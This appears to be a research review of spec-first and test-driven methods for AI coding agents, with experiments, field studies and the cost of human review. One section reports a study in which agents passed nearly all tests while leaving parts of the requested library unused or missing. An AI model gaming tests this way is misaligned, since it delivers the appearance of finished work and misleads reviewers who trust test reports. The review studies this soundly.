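| Measure | Default prompt | TDD instructions | TDD instructions and test map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues solved | 31% | 31% | 29% |
| Issues for which the agent submitted a change | 86% | 75% | 74% |
| Existing tests that the changes broke | 6.08% | 9.94% | 1.82% |
| Changes that broke at least one test | 30.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

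Alonso and colleagues conclude that instructions about procedure increased regressions, while information about which tests to run reduced them. They suspect that the long TDD instructions took up space the small model needed for the code, and that the agent attempted more ambitious changes without information about what these might break.

However, a few changes account for nearly all of the difference. With TDD instructions alone, the agent broke every existing test on five issues, and four of these account for 683 of its 799 broken tests. The agent with the map submitted nothing on those four issues. Excluding them, the share of broken tests under TDD instructions falls to 1.6%, slightly below the figure for the map. Similarly, two issues account for 402 of the 562 tests broken under the default prompt. On one of these, the agent broke 322 tests with the default prompt and 12 with the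 map, which is the clearest sign in the data that the map can help.

The agent held back on 26 issues when it had the map and on 25 when it had TDD instructions but no map, although Alonso and colleagues credit the map with making it hold back when a change looked risky. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect either benefit or harm for a typical change. Any team that runs its tests before merging would also catch and reject a change that breaks every existing test.

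A second trial with another small model covered only 25 issues. The model solved eight with the map and six without it, and its changes broke no existing tests in either case. Alonso and colleagues warn that TDD instructions may not worsen the performance of larger models.

### Giving the agent tests that people wrote

The largest gains come from web applications with acceptance tests written by people. In *From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), agents had to build 20 applications from short descriptions. A system called TDDev started each application, and a second AI agent clicked through it in a browser to check whether it passed the tests. When a test failed, TDDev sent the coding agent a report of the steps taken and what had appeared on the page.

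Liang and colleagues tried three versions. In the *incremental* version, the agent built one feature at a time and had to get it working, with up to five attempts, before continuing. In the *whole-project* version, the agent built everything, received all the failures together and repaired them in up to five rounds. In the *agentic* version, the agent had the same tools but decided for itself when to test and when to stop. The baseline agent received the same tests as text, but had no browser tools and could not revise its work after submitting it.

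The figures below are the average share of the human-written tests that the finished applications passed, with half credit for a partial pass.

| Coding agent and model | Baseline | Incremental | Whole-project | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.8% | 84.6% | 83.2% | 91.5% |
| Minimal agent, MiniMax-M3 | 65.1% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 87.3% |
| OpenCode, MiniMax-M3 | 72.0% | 89.2% | 88.8% | 88.9% |
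| Minimal agent, Qwen3.5, testing its own work | 75.0% | 79.8% | 70.6% | 74.2% |
| Minimal agent, Qwen3.5, with Sonnet as tester | 75.0% | 84.4% | 81.8% | 84.4% |

With Sonnet and MiniMax, every version produced a statistically significant gain of 15.5 to 23.7 percentage points. With Qwen3.5 in both roles, there was no reliable gain, and two of the three versions did slightly worse than the baseline. A good test can still do harm if the system running it is unreliable, and Qwen often reported its own mistakes in the browser as application faults. It labelled 56% of its checks as failures, and under the incremental version the coding agent abandoned almost half of the features. When Sonnet took over the testing, failed checks fell to 21% and abandoned features to 12%.

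The configurations that improved used between 1.2 and 7.5 million extra tokens per application. The whole-project version used the fewest. With Sonnet, it used 1.5 million extra tokens to gain 15.5 points, while the agentic version used 4.0 million to gain 23.7. At an illustrative price of $3 per million tokens, each point cost 29 cents with the whole-project version and 51 cents with the agentic version, both within the range of the SpecFirst experiment.

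There are two reasons to discount these gains. The final score came from the same human-written tests the agents had been working to pass, so it does not show whether the rest of the application improved. The baseline agents also had no second attempt. A fairer comparison would have given them a browser and the same number of rounds, but told them to look for faults without the tests.

### The person's share of the work

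TDDev can also draft the acceptance tests for a person to correct before the agent starts, which is probably how most teams would use it. Across the full benchmark of 101 applications, the drafts covered 89% of the requirements that people had written. The missing requirements were mostly details that the short description did not mention, such as a confirmation message or the order of a list, so only someone who knows what the users need can add them.

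The drafts averaged 23.5 tests per application, compared with 6.4 in the human-written sets. If a person needs a minute to check each test, reviewing a draft takes about 24 minutes. The gain with Sonnet was 1.0 to 1.5 more working requirements per application, so the review saves time if finding and fixing one missing requirement later would take more than about 16 to 24 minutes. That seems likely for most web applications, though the estimate leaves out token use and assumes that reviewed drafts work as well as the human-written tests did.

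Liang and colleagues also observed three professional developers, who each built an application with and without TDDev. Without it, they spent an average of 4.7 minutes checking the result and telling the tool what to correct. They did not have to intervene after the agent started when they used TDDev, but they had already revised the proposed tests. The comparison leaves out the time this revision took, which is the most important figure for a team deciding whether to require a specification.

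Checking tests can prevent mistakes in them, and it also forces a person to settle what the request left open. Liang and colleagues cite TiCoder, a system that, before writing any code, shows the user possible tests and has them say which ones match what they want. The share of problems it solved at the first attempt rose by 46 percentage points after five such checks. Of the methods in these experiments, this is the closest to specification-first oversight, although TiCoder generates code from a description instead of working through a repository as an agent does.

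### Why some experiments found a gain and others did not

Much of the disagreement between these experiments comes from differences in what the comparison agents could already do. In Böckeler's test and the Zstandard experiment, agents without TDD instructions wrote tests anyway and could run them. The instruction changed when agents wrote tests and how many they wrote, and neither seems to matter much. The baseline agents in the TDDev experiment could not see their applications in a browser, so the tests provided information they could not otherwise get. Studies of human programmers show the same pattern, with TDD producing large gains over groups that tested little and almost none over groups that tested as they went.

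The kind of task matters for a similar reason. An agent fixing a bug in an established project can learn a lot from the surrounding code and existing tests, but an agent building a web application from a short description has neither. Many of the application's faults also appear only when someone clicks through the pages.

Whether a system enforces TDD matters less than it might seem. A prompt often fails to make an agent follow TDD, and even Böckeler's carefully tuned instructions did not produce perfect adherence. TDD-Agent and the incremental version of TDDev control the order in software, and both improved results. But Sonnet did better still with the agentic version, which let it choose when to test. Every run of that version used the testing tool, on average seven times with Sonnet and 12 times with MiniMax. In all of these successful systems, the agent received test results it could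 act on.

Improving tests also helps in a way that adding more does not. The Zstandard agents doubled their tests without covering the difficult cases, while TDD-Agent's gains came as its tests became more accurate. People can improve tests further by adding facts the agent can't access, such as how long a reset link should last. The TDDev experiment did not measure this benefit, because its baseline agents could read the same tests. Measuring it would require withholding the human-written tests from one group of agents, giving both groups the same number of rounds, and judging the results with tests neither group had seen.

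### Passing the tests without delivering what people asked for

Agents sometimes satisfy tests without meeting the intent behind them. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) measured how often this happened on one task. Two agents, based on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, had to rebuild a web table component as a library that other developers could reuse. In 12 of 18 runs, the agent could run 222 tests while it worked but could not read the tests' code.

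In seven of those 12 runs (two of six with Claude and five of six with GPT), parts of the requested library were unused or missing, even though the result passed at least 221 of the 222 tests. Someone reading only the test report could not have distinguished these results from complete ones.

Access to the tests still helped the agents a lot. In the six runs without it, they delivered real libraries that passed only 148 to 189 of the tests. A team that withheld the tests would have avoided one problem but ended up with many ordinary faults in the library.

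Telling the agent that the tests were only an aid may have helped a little. The problem appeared in two of six runs with that warning and in five of six with looser instructions, but the two sets of instructions also differed in other ways, and there were very few runs. Ma and colleagues studied a single task, in which the tests could reach the library only through a separate demonstration program, so the problem could be much less common in everyday changes.

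A team can reduce the risk by turning the rest of the request into acceptance criteria. A team that wants a reusable library can build its own small program on top of the library and run the tests against that program. It can also withhold some tests until the agent has finished. For the password-reset link, it could withhold the test that a link still works after 29 minutes, which would expose a program that refuses every link. The prose spec should still state the whole rule so the agent does not have to guess it.

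## Field data from teams and repositories that use specifications

Most experiments on agents end once the researchers have tested the finished code, so they miss the defects that users report later and the time a team spends keeping its specs up to date. Records from real projects can cover both. Hill's *Does Spec-Driven Development Reduce Defects?* (2026) draws on 88,052 pull requests in 119 repositories.

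There are too many pull requests to read, so Hill infers from visible signs whether a change had a spec. Agarwal and colleagues list three of these signs: a linked issue, a reference to a specification or design document, and structured requirements in the pull request's description.

These signs cover much more than specification-first oversight. A linked issue may say only "old reset links still work". Developers usually write the description when they submit a change, so they can add the requirements after the agent has finished the code. If a team settles the 30-minute limit in a meeting or a private ticket system, the pull request may show no sign of a spec. Random misclassification of this kind makes the two groups look more alike than they are. Equal defect rates would therefore be weak evidence against specs, and a lower rate among documented changes would not show that approval before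 coding had caused it.

### How specs can look harmful when they help

Developers choose which changes get a spec, and they are more likely to write one for a difficult change. In an invented example, a spec always cuts the chance of a defect by a fifth, and developers write one for 80% of complex changes but only 20% of simple ones.

| | Simple changes | Complex changes | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
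| With a spec | 8 defects in 200 (4%) | 128 defects in 800 (16%) | 136 defects in 1,000 (13.6%) |
| Without a spec | 40 defects in 800 (5%) | 40 defects in 200 (20%) | 80 defects in 1,000 (8%) |

In the last column, changes with a spec have 70% more defects, even though the spec helped with both kinds of change. This is confounding, because difficulty affects both which changes get a spec and how they turn out. Confounding can also make specs look more effective than they are if careful teams are the ones that write them, as may have happened with TDD at IBM and Microsoft.

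Comparing changes of similar size and type within the same repository can reduce the problem but not eliminate it, because the data seldom show whether a developer thought a change was risky.

### Repositories with better and worse specs

Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, assessed the specs themselves rather than looking for signs that a repository had specs. They selected 114 public repositories with English specs for AI agents and at least ten GitHub stars. Two researchers scored every repository from 0 to 3 on each of ten qualities, such as whether its requirements were unambiguous, complete and checkable. Seven of these qualities come from the requirements standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148. The table shows the medians for repositories with low, middle and high scores. This part of the study excludes five of the repositories, and nine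 more had no usable code analysis.

| Median | Bottom third (up to 18 points) | Middle third (19–22) | Top third (23 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of commits that fix bugs | 20.4% | 20.0% | 11.8% |
| Suspected bugs per 1,000 lines | 0.248 | 0.278 | 0.235 |
| Suspected vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines | 0.178 | 0.274 | 0.092 |
| Code complexity per 1,000 lines | 162.3 | 161.7 | 137.2 |
| Contributors | 3 | 5.5 | 12.5 |
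| Commits | 439 | 917.5 | 942 |

The share of bug fixes was almost the same in the bottom and middle thirds and lower in the top third. Bug density had a weak negative correlation with the score across all repositories, but the 5% difference between the top and bottom thirds was not statistically significant. Vulnerability density was about half as high in the top third as in the bottom third, but it was highest in the middle third.

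The bug and vulnerability counts come from SonarQube, a program that searches code for suspicious patterns without running it. SonarQube can't check whether a reset link lasts as long as it should, so it misses the kind of mistake a spec is most likely to prevent.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks because Claudino and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect a difference only in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values, raising the one for bug-fix commits from 0.034 to about 0.07, above the usual 5% threshold. The difference in complexity would still be significant.

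### Why larger projects could produce the same pattern

Projects in the top third had about four times as many contributors as those in the bottom third. A project with 12 contributors has more people to review changes before they are merged, and more reason to write things down, because newcomers need to know what to build. It could therefore have both better specs and fewer bug-fix commits even if the specs had no effect on the code. Claudino and colleagues acknowledge that the number of contributors may affect the specs, rather than the other way around.

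Project maturity could have a similar effect. A new project's developers may still be changing its basic design, so they commit many fixes and have had little time to refine the specs. Both figures may improve as the project matures.

Another difficulty is that the researchers measured fixes as a share of commits, counting those whose message begins with a word such as "fix", "bugfix" or "hotfix". This share falls when a project makes more commits of other kinds, even if the number of fixes stays the same. A project with 20 fixes in 100 commits has a share of 20%, but if it makes 70 more commits for new features, specs and plans, the share falls to 11.8%. A repository with the median number of commits and the median share for its group would have about 111 fixes in the top third and 90 in the bottom third, so the larger projects may have fixed more bugs rather than fewer.

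Claudino and colleagues did not adjust for project size, age or programming language, and they describe the associations as a source of hypotheses. One of the 15 practitioners they interviewed recalled having to redo large subsystems completely because nobody had stated the constraints, which is one plausible mechanism for the associations. But every repository in the sample already had specs, so the study compares better specs with worse ones and provides little evidence about whether a team should require a spec at all.

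### Prompts and what became of the code

Data on individual requests avoids some of the problems of comparing whole projects. Sserunjogi, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes*, studied 265 pull requests in which developers had shared a link to a ChatGPT conversation. They scored each prompt from 0 to 2 on three qualities:

- **Context:** whether it included the relevant code and evidence such as a log or an error message
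- **Specificity:** whether it stated the goal, the scope and the constraints
- **Verification:** whether it gave a way to check the answer, such as a test or an example of the expected output

ChatGPT was more likely to produce usable code when the prompt had more context and specificity. Developers were more likely to adopt the code when the prompt included a way to check it. In the password-reset example, "a link sent 31 minutes ago must fail" would raise the prompt's verification score. More of the adopted code reached the final change when the prompt had more context. Concrete checks were also useful in Smékal's experiment, where acceptance scenarios were the most useful part of the spec.

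Sserunjogi and colleagues point out, however, that adopted code isn't necessarily correct. A developer who can say how to check an answer may also understand the problem better and be more able to use the answer. The sample contains only conversations that developers chose to share, and some may have shared only the last, successful one. The researchers therefore dropped the number of turns from their analysis, though it would have been their closest measure of overhead.

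In a test of whether a language model could do the scoring, the model scored context too low and inconsistently judged verification, the quality most closely linked to adoption. Anyone grading the specs behind tens of thousands of pull requests faces the same problem.

### Three teams before and after Spec Kit

Farrag followed 14 engineers in three web development teams for two months before and two months after they adopted Spec Kit. Writing a spec for a medium-sized feature took 45 to 90 minutes. Lead time, the number of working days from starting a feature to delivering it, fell from 8–12 to 6–9, a reduction of a quarter at the midpoints.

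If Spec Kit caused the reduction, it saved more calendar time than the specs took to write. It may still not have saved labour, because lead time includes the days when a feature waits for someone to pick it up. A feature can arrive two days sooner even if people spend an hour longer on it. And if a team writes the spec before it officially starts the feature, the lead time leaves out the step that Farrag wanted to assess.

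There was no control group, and lead times could have shortened over the four months for other reasons. The engineers may have become more familiar with their agents or received better models. They may have split their work into smaller features once they had to write a spec for each. Teams also tend to try a new process after a bad period, and the next period is likely to be better whatever they do.

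Two months is also too short to show whether a gain lasts. Claudino and colleagues cite a study of projects that adopted Cursor, in which the gain in speed was temporary but the increases in code complexity and code analysis warnings persisted. A two-month pilot might have recorded only the gain. Farrag presents the pilot as an illustration with approximate figures, and it is best used that way. Its most useful figure is the authoring time, because few other sources report it.

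### An unfavourable trial of Spec Kit

Scott Logic's *Putting Spec Kit Through Its Paces* (2025) gives a much higher figure for human time. Its author removed a working feature of about 1,000 lines from a hobby app for recording go-kart sessions, then rebuilt it with Spec Kit and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The feature manages a list of race circuits and uses the phone's location to suggest the nearest one.

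| | Spec Kit, circuit list | Spec Kit, location | Usual method, whole feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's running time | 33.5 minutes | 23.5 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Human review and testing | 3.5 hours | About 2 hours | 24 minutes |
| Lines of code | 689 | About 300 | About 1,000 |
| Lines of documents | 2,577 | 2,262 | None |

With the usual method, the author gave the agent small requests and reviewed the code from one step while the agent worked on the next. Spec Kit took nearly 14 times as much human time. That included two hours reviewing the plan for the circuit list, which the author thought might not have been necessary. Without those two hours, Spec Kit still took about nine times as much.

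The documents did not offset this by improving the code. The rebuilt feature failed at first because a form never loaded the list of circuits, a coding error with no corresponding mistake in the spec. One document was four times as long as the module it described. The draft spec had some useful points, including a reminder that existing session data would have to move to the new format.

On these figures, Spec Kit added about five hours of human time. If it had cut the chance of a late defect by 8 percentage points, as in the earlier example of the reset link, it would have made up for that time only if such a defect took up at least 64 hours. Very few defects in a hobby app could take that long.

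This project stood to gain unusually little from a spec, though. The author had already built the feature and knew exactly what it should do, so the spec had few questions to settle. The author was also the app's only developer, so nobody else needed to agree to the design or understand it later. GitHub now suggests a shorter path for small features, and a reviewer who skimmed the plan would have lost much less time. The trial is good evidence that the full process can be wasteful for a small, familiar feature, but it didn't test what happens when several people disagree about what they want.

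In another trial, the software firm OrangeLoops used Spec Kit and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to build a mobile app and the server behind it. According to OrangeLoops's *Spec-Driven Development with AI* (2026), the code took about two hours to generate and four days to test, debug and review. It needed a great deal of checking even with a written spec, but without a second version built from ordinary prompts, we can't tell whether the spec shortened that work.

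### A course with 14 students

*Practical Implementation Report on Introducing Spec-Driven Development Using AI Agents* (Tanaka, Igaki and colleagues, 2026) describes teaching spec-driven development to 14 third-year students at the Osaka Institute of Technology, who built web applications in four teams. An agent first investigated the existing code and wrote a plan, which the students were supposed to check before letting it write code. The agent then reviewed the result.

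Tanaka and colleagues compared the lines of code each student added per week with those from the three previous years, when the course had 25 to 38 students. Students in 2024 and 2025 generally added more than those in 2022 and 2023, and they link the increase to the spread of AI tools.

The increase can't be credited to specs, because the 2024 students had not learned spec-driven development and the 2025 students did not add significantly more code than the 2024 students in any week. Lines of code are also a poor measure of progress, since a clumsy solution can take more lines than a good one.

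The teams also used the method differently, so an average over the class mixes quite different ways of working. One team relied on AI for coding but hardly used it for investigation and planning. No team used it much for review.

Instructors interviewed each student every week and scored how well they understood their code from 0 to 3. In the ninth week, three of the four teams used AI heavily for coding, and their scores dropped. The scores recovered the following week, perhaps because the instructors had pointed out the problem. The team that used AI least for coding kept high scores throughout. With so few students, the overall relationship between AI use and understanding was not statistically significant. Still, an approved plan evidently did not ensure that students could explain the resulting code, even though their instructors had told them they must.

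### Results from people with a stake in the method

Many of the most favourable figures come from people who developed or sell what they assess. EY, a consultancy that advises companies on adopting such methods, promises delivery times up to 50% shorter and 40% fewer defects in *Will AI Specification-Driven Development Redefine Software Design?* "Up to" describes the best case, which may be far from the average.

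Microsoft's *Engineering the Frontier Firm* credits spec-driven development with less rework and earlier agreement among the people involved. Microsoft owns GitHub, which makes Spec Kit, and offers its internal approach as a model for customers. It therefore has good access to the facts but little reason to publicise a trial that went badly.

*Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) reports a case study by Marri in which a banking application had 73% fewer security defects when the agent worked under written security principles covering ten serious classes of weakness. Development was reportedly no slower. The comparison was with unconstrained generation, so the result may show only that an agent avoids known weaknesses more often when given a list of them. A short list in the prompt might work nearly as well as a full spec process.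 Agarwal and colleagues mention two frameworks, one for security, whose authors evaluated them on their own systems.

*Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* describes a similar case, in which the author built both the coding agent and the program it changed. The change covered 189 files, took three days and cost $2,430. Despite many rounds of correcting the spec beforehand, the agent made 116 corrections to the code while checking it against the spec. The author saw no bugs in roughly 30 later sessions, an impressive result for a change the author had thought nearly impossible to make step by step. However, there was no second attempt without a spec to compare it with, and 30 sessions by one user could miss a fault that appears only occasionally.

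A figure from someone with an interest in the outcome can still be right, but that interest affects which projects people write about, what they compare them with and when they stop counting. Independent authors have preferences too, and Scott Logic's author is openly sceptical. Scott Logic's trial is still easier to assess than EY's claim because the time for each step and the code are both public.

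### What project records reveal about overhead

A repository records when someone added a spec, how often it changed, how long it is and who commented on it. A researcher can use the dates to estimate the delay between the first draft of a spec and the first code, or to count the specs nobody has changed since the feature shipped. The agent's logs show how many tokens it used. Together, these data can give a fair picture of waiting, token use and some of the upkeep.

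The time spent writing and reviewing specs is much harder to measure this way. If a developer approves a plan two hours after the agent wrote it, the record looks the same whether the developer studied it for two hours or glanced at it after lunch. Agarwal and colleagues state that their repository data does not measure effort. Measuring it would require developers to log their time, as they did in the projects that Menzies and colleagues analysed.

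The few available figures for human time also measure different things. Farrag's covers only writing a spec, while Scott Logic's covers reviewing documents and code. The two figures are so far apart that a team would do better to time five or ten of its own features than to rely on either.

Good observational studies can still narrow the range of plausible effects. If several teams in one company adopt specs at different times, researchers can compare the change in each team that adopts them with the change in teams that haven't yet. This removes the effect of a new model that reaches every team at once, but the results could still reflect whatever made some teams adopt specs earlier.

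### What a randomised trial would have to measure

A trial could randomly assign each change to a spec or to ordinary prompting. Difficult changes would then be about equally common in both groups, and better models would reach both at the same time. Researchers would need to count all the time spent on a change from its first discussion until several months after release, including work on specs for features that the team later abandoned. People who did not know which changes had a spec should judge the defects.

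They would also have to measure time instead of relying on developers' estimates. Farrag cites a 2025 trial by the evaluation group METR in which 16 experienced developers expected AI tools to make them 24% faster. They were 19% slower but still believed the tools had helped. Developers could be just as wrong about the time a spec saves.

The trial should include a third group that spends similar effort on thinking ahead without writing a spec. InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* (2026) reports an experiment with small functions in which models succeeded 59% of the time when they wrote the code directly, 92% when they wrote a spec first, and 95% when they only reasoned about difficult cases first. Without the third group, the whole gain would have appeared to come from the spec.

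Late defects are uncommon, so the trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of changes with late defects from 20% to 12%, it would need about 325 changes in each group. Fourteen developers who each finished one change a week would take 46 weeks to complete all 650. Detecting a fall from 20% to 16% would take more than 1,400 changes per group. A difference in working hours might show up much sooner, because every change takes working time but only a few have a late defect.

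A serious drawback of assigning single changes is that the two groups may become more alike. A spec for one feature may help with the next, and developers who have learned to settle questions early will probably do so in their ordinary prompts too. To measure upkeep and long-term benefits, researchers would have to assign whole teams or separate parts of a product, which requires many more developers.

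## What it costs people to review and supervise coding agents

If a team lets an agent start without a spec, someone still has to read the finished code, run it and compare it with what the team wanted. The more effort this takes, the more effort the team can justify putting into a spec beforehand.

### How much time AI saves the author

The best-known measurement is a METR trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on tasks from their own open-source projects between February and June 2025. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers were 19% slower with AI, but Willison reports that they estimated afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown. The trial tested the tools of early 2025, so it is a poor guide to current agents.

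METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers. For the ten who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided any issue that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken, which makes it harder to measure how much time supervision takes.

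Later estimates are higher but inconclusive. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, perhaps because AI leads people to take on less important tasks that it has made quick to do. METR's staff, who know the 2025 result, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

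METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6. Nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so it shows that newer models save more time than older ones, but not how much time they save compared with using no AI.

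### A company that doubled its pull requests

When developers write code faster, their colleagues have more to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year, with no limit on tokens. The company approached the target after ten months.

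| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

AI may not account for the whole increase. When He, Agarwal and colleagues compared developers who had started using AI with coworkers in the same month, they estimated AI's effect at about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase affected everyone at once, and could have come from better models or something else.

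The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, because the company also had more developers. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. If the percentages in the table apply to all pull requests, about nine times as many as before went through without human review.

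The share of pull requests that developers later reverted did not rise. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but reverts are a crude measure because they happen only when someone notices a fault and undoes the whole change. A developer with an agent may find it easier to patch the fault instead. He, Agarwal and colleagues point out that their data do not cover defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain.

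*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people in popular Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs as the people's, or less likely. But the projects' maintainers had accepted all of these changes, so the comparison can't show what would happen with less review.

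Pull requests labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. This is elapsed time, and much of it may be waiting. The AI-labelled pull requests drew slightly more comments but went through no more rounds of revision than the others.

Other researchers found more revision. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records from 718 firms and found that after firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revising. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds than human-written code.

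Human review has not declined everywhere. In the open-source AI projects covered by *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), people other than the submitter kept reviewing about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8 percentage points lower, but a few very prolific contributors probably caused the gap, since it disappeared when each contributor counted equally.

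### What reviewers say about the load

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. Of those surveyed, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, and 22% said it had become easier.

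Respondents who remembered the time before AI compared it with the present:

| Experience | More often now | Less often now |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |
| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

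In addition, 56% said they put more effort into checking whether a change addresses the right problem. Authors also discuss designs with reviewers less before submitting code, partly because it is now so quick to build something and try it. Both findings suggest that teams now use code review to settle questions of intent that they used to settle earlier. One interviewee described trying to coach an author's agent through review comments, which the author did little more than pass on.

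More than half of respondents also felt more drained by review than before, and a similar share had less patience for it. Tired reviewers probably miss more problems, though the survey did not test this.

Using AI to review code did not solve the problem. Of all respondents, 82% had used it, and most thought it made their reviews faster and better. But those who used it found it slightly harder to keep up than those who did not, probably because overloaded reviewers are the most likely to use AI. Just over half said that AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time.

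### How a fixed review capacity limits delivery

If a team insists that a person review every change, the number it can deliver each week is

delivered = min(*N*, *C* ÷ *r*)

where *N* is the number of changes written, *C* the hours available for review and *r* the hours each review takes. Suppose, with invented figures except for the review hours, that five developers each review for 8 hours a week, the middle of the range in the survey. If a review takes an hour, they can handle 40 changes.

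Before using agents, the team wrote and delivered 30 changes a week. With agents it writes 60 but can deliver only 40, so writing twice as many changes raises delivery by only a third. The other 20 join the queue each week, and after four weeks 80 changes are waiting, which is two weeks of review work. If the changes also grow, so that each takes 75 minutes to review, the team can deliver only 32 a week, two more than it did without agents.

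Delays start before the team reaches its limit. The simplest queueing model treats the team as one reviewer and assumes changes arrive at random. In that model, a change takes an average of half a working day to get through review when the team writes 30 a week, and two and a half days when it writes 38.

To deliver all 60 changes, the team could find 20 more hours for review, cut each review to 40 minutes, or let 20 changes through without human review. The company whose pull requests doubled found some extra reviewers but relied mostly on quicker approvals and automated review. Among changes that still received a written comment from a person, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge in 2026, compared with at least 63 hours before the surge.

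### More code than finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that productivity gains similarly shrank between writing code and releasing it among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Autocomplete raised commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But developers worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

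Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of the work combines what arrives from the previous stage with new human effort. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25. This number describes how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, and zero would mean not at all. If the two inputs have equal weight, which is an assumption made here for illustration, a stage produces

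*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *X* is the work arriving from the previous stage and *H* is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling *X* while *H* stays the same raises output by 21%. Multiplying *X* by ten raises it by 26%, and no further increase in *X* adds anything noticeable.

Review is only part of this bottleneck. The steepest drop in the data comes before review is required. Lines of code rose about 17-fold, but commits rose less than threefold. Agents may write longer programs or commit more code at a time. The number of releases could also understate what users received, because one release can contain many improvements. Still, the researchers found a similar gap in four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose moderately overall but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

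Extra code can also slow a team down after the team merges it. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have. That gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from a code-analysis tool rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%, and both increases lasted.

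Most of the added complexity came from having more code. After adjusting for the projects' growth, the researchers attributed an increase in complexity of about 9% to Cursor. Complexity alone probably did not end the gain in speed, because they estimate it would have had to rise about threefold to cancel Cursor's effect. They suspect many developers lost interest after the initial excitement.

Most of these projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, when agents were much weaker. At the company with the doubling target, the average developer's gain was still about 1.4 times nine months after starting to use AI. The gain may therefore be temporary only with early tools and in volunteer projects. The lasting complexity is more worrying for reviewers, who will presumably need longer to understand each later change.

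### Whether a spec shortens the review

A spec reduces reviewers' workload only if it saves them more time than it takes to read. Suppose the five developers above also review the specs, at 10 minutes each. If knowing the intent cuts a code review from 60 minutes to 40, each change takes 50 minutes to review, including its spec, and the team can deliver 48 changes a week instead of 40. If it cuts the code review only to 55 minutes, the team can deliver 37.

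A spec can also prevent repeat reviews. If one change in five solves the wrong problem and needs a second full review, and specs halve that share, they save an average of six minutes per change. That offsets the time needed to read the short spec for the reset link, but not a Spec Kit document. Code reviewers save more time if someone else, such as a product manager, approves the spec, because reading it then takes no time away from code review.

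No published experiment seems to have timed people reviewing the same changes with and without a spec, and the available evidence is mostly assertion. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes a practitioner who finds that code built from "your own specification is a lot less effort to review". This is plausible, but the practitioner had already decided what to build and how. A colleague new to the spec has to read and understand it before it can save any effort.

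Newman and colleagues have the best evidence from reviewers, though it consists of opinions. Giving reviewers more context on the author's intent ranked second among 14 ways to ease the reviewing load, just behind having code authors review their own work first. Of the respondents, 36% had provided such context or seen it provided, and 26% put this among the two most helpful options. One engineering manager asks the team to keep a plan with every change that explains the design and the reasons for it.

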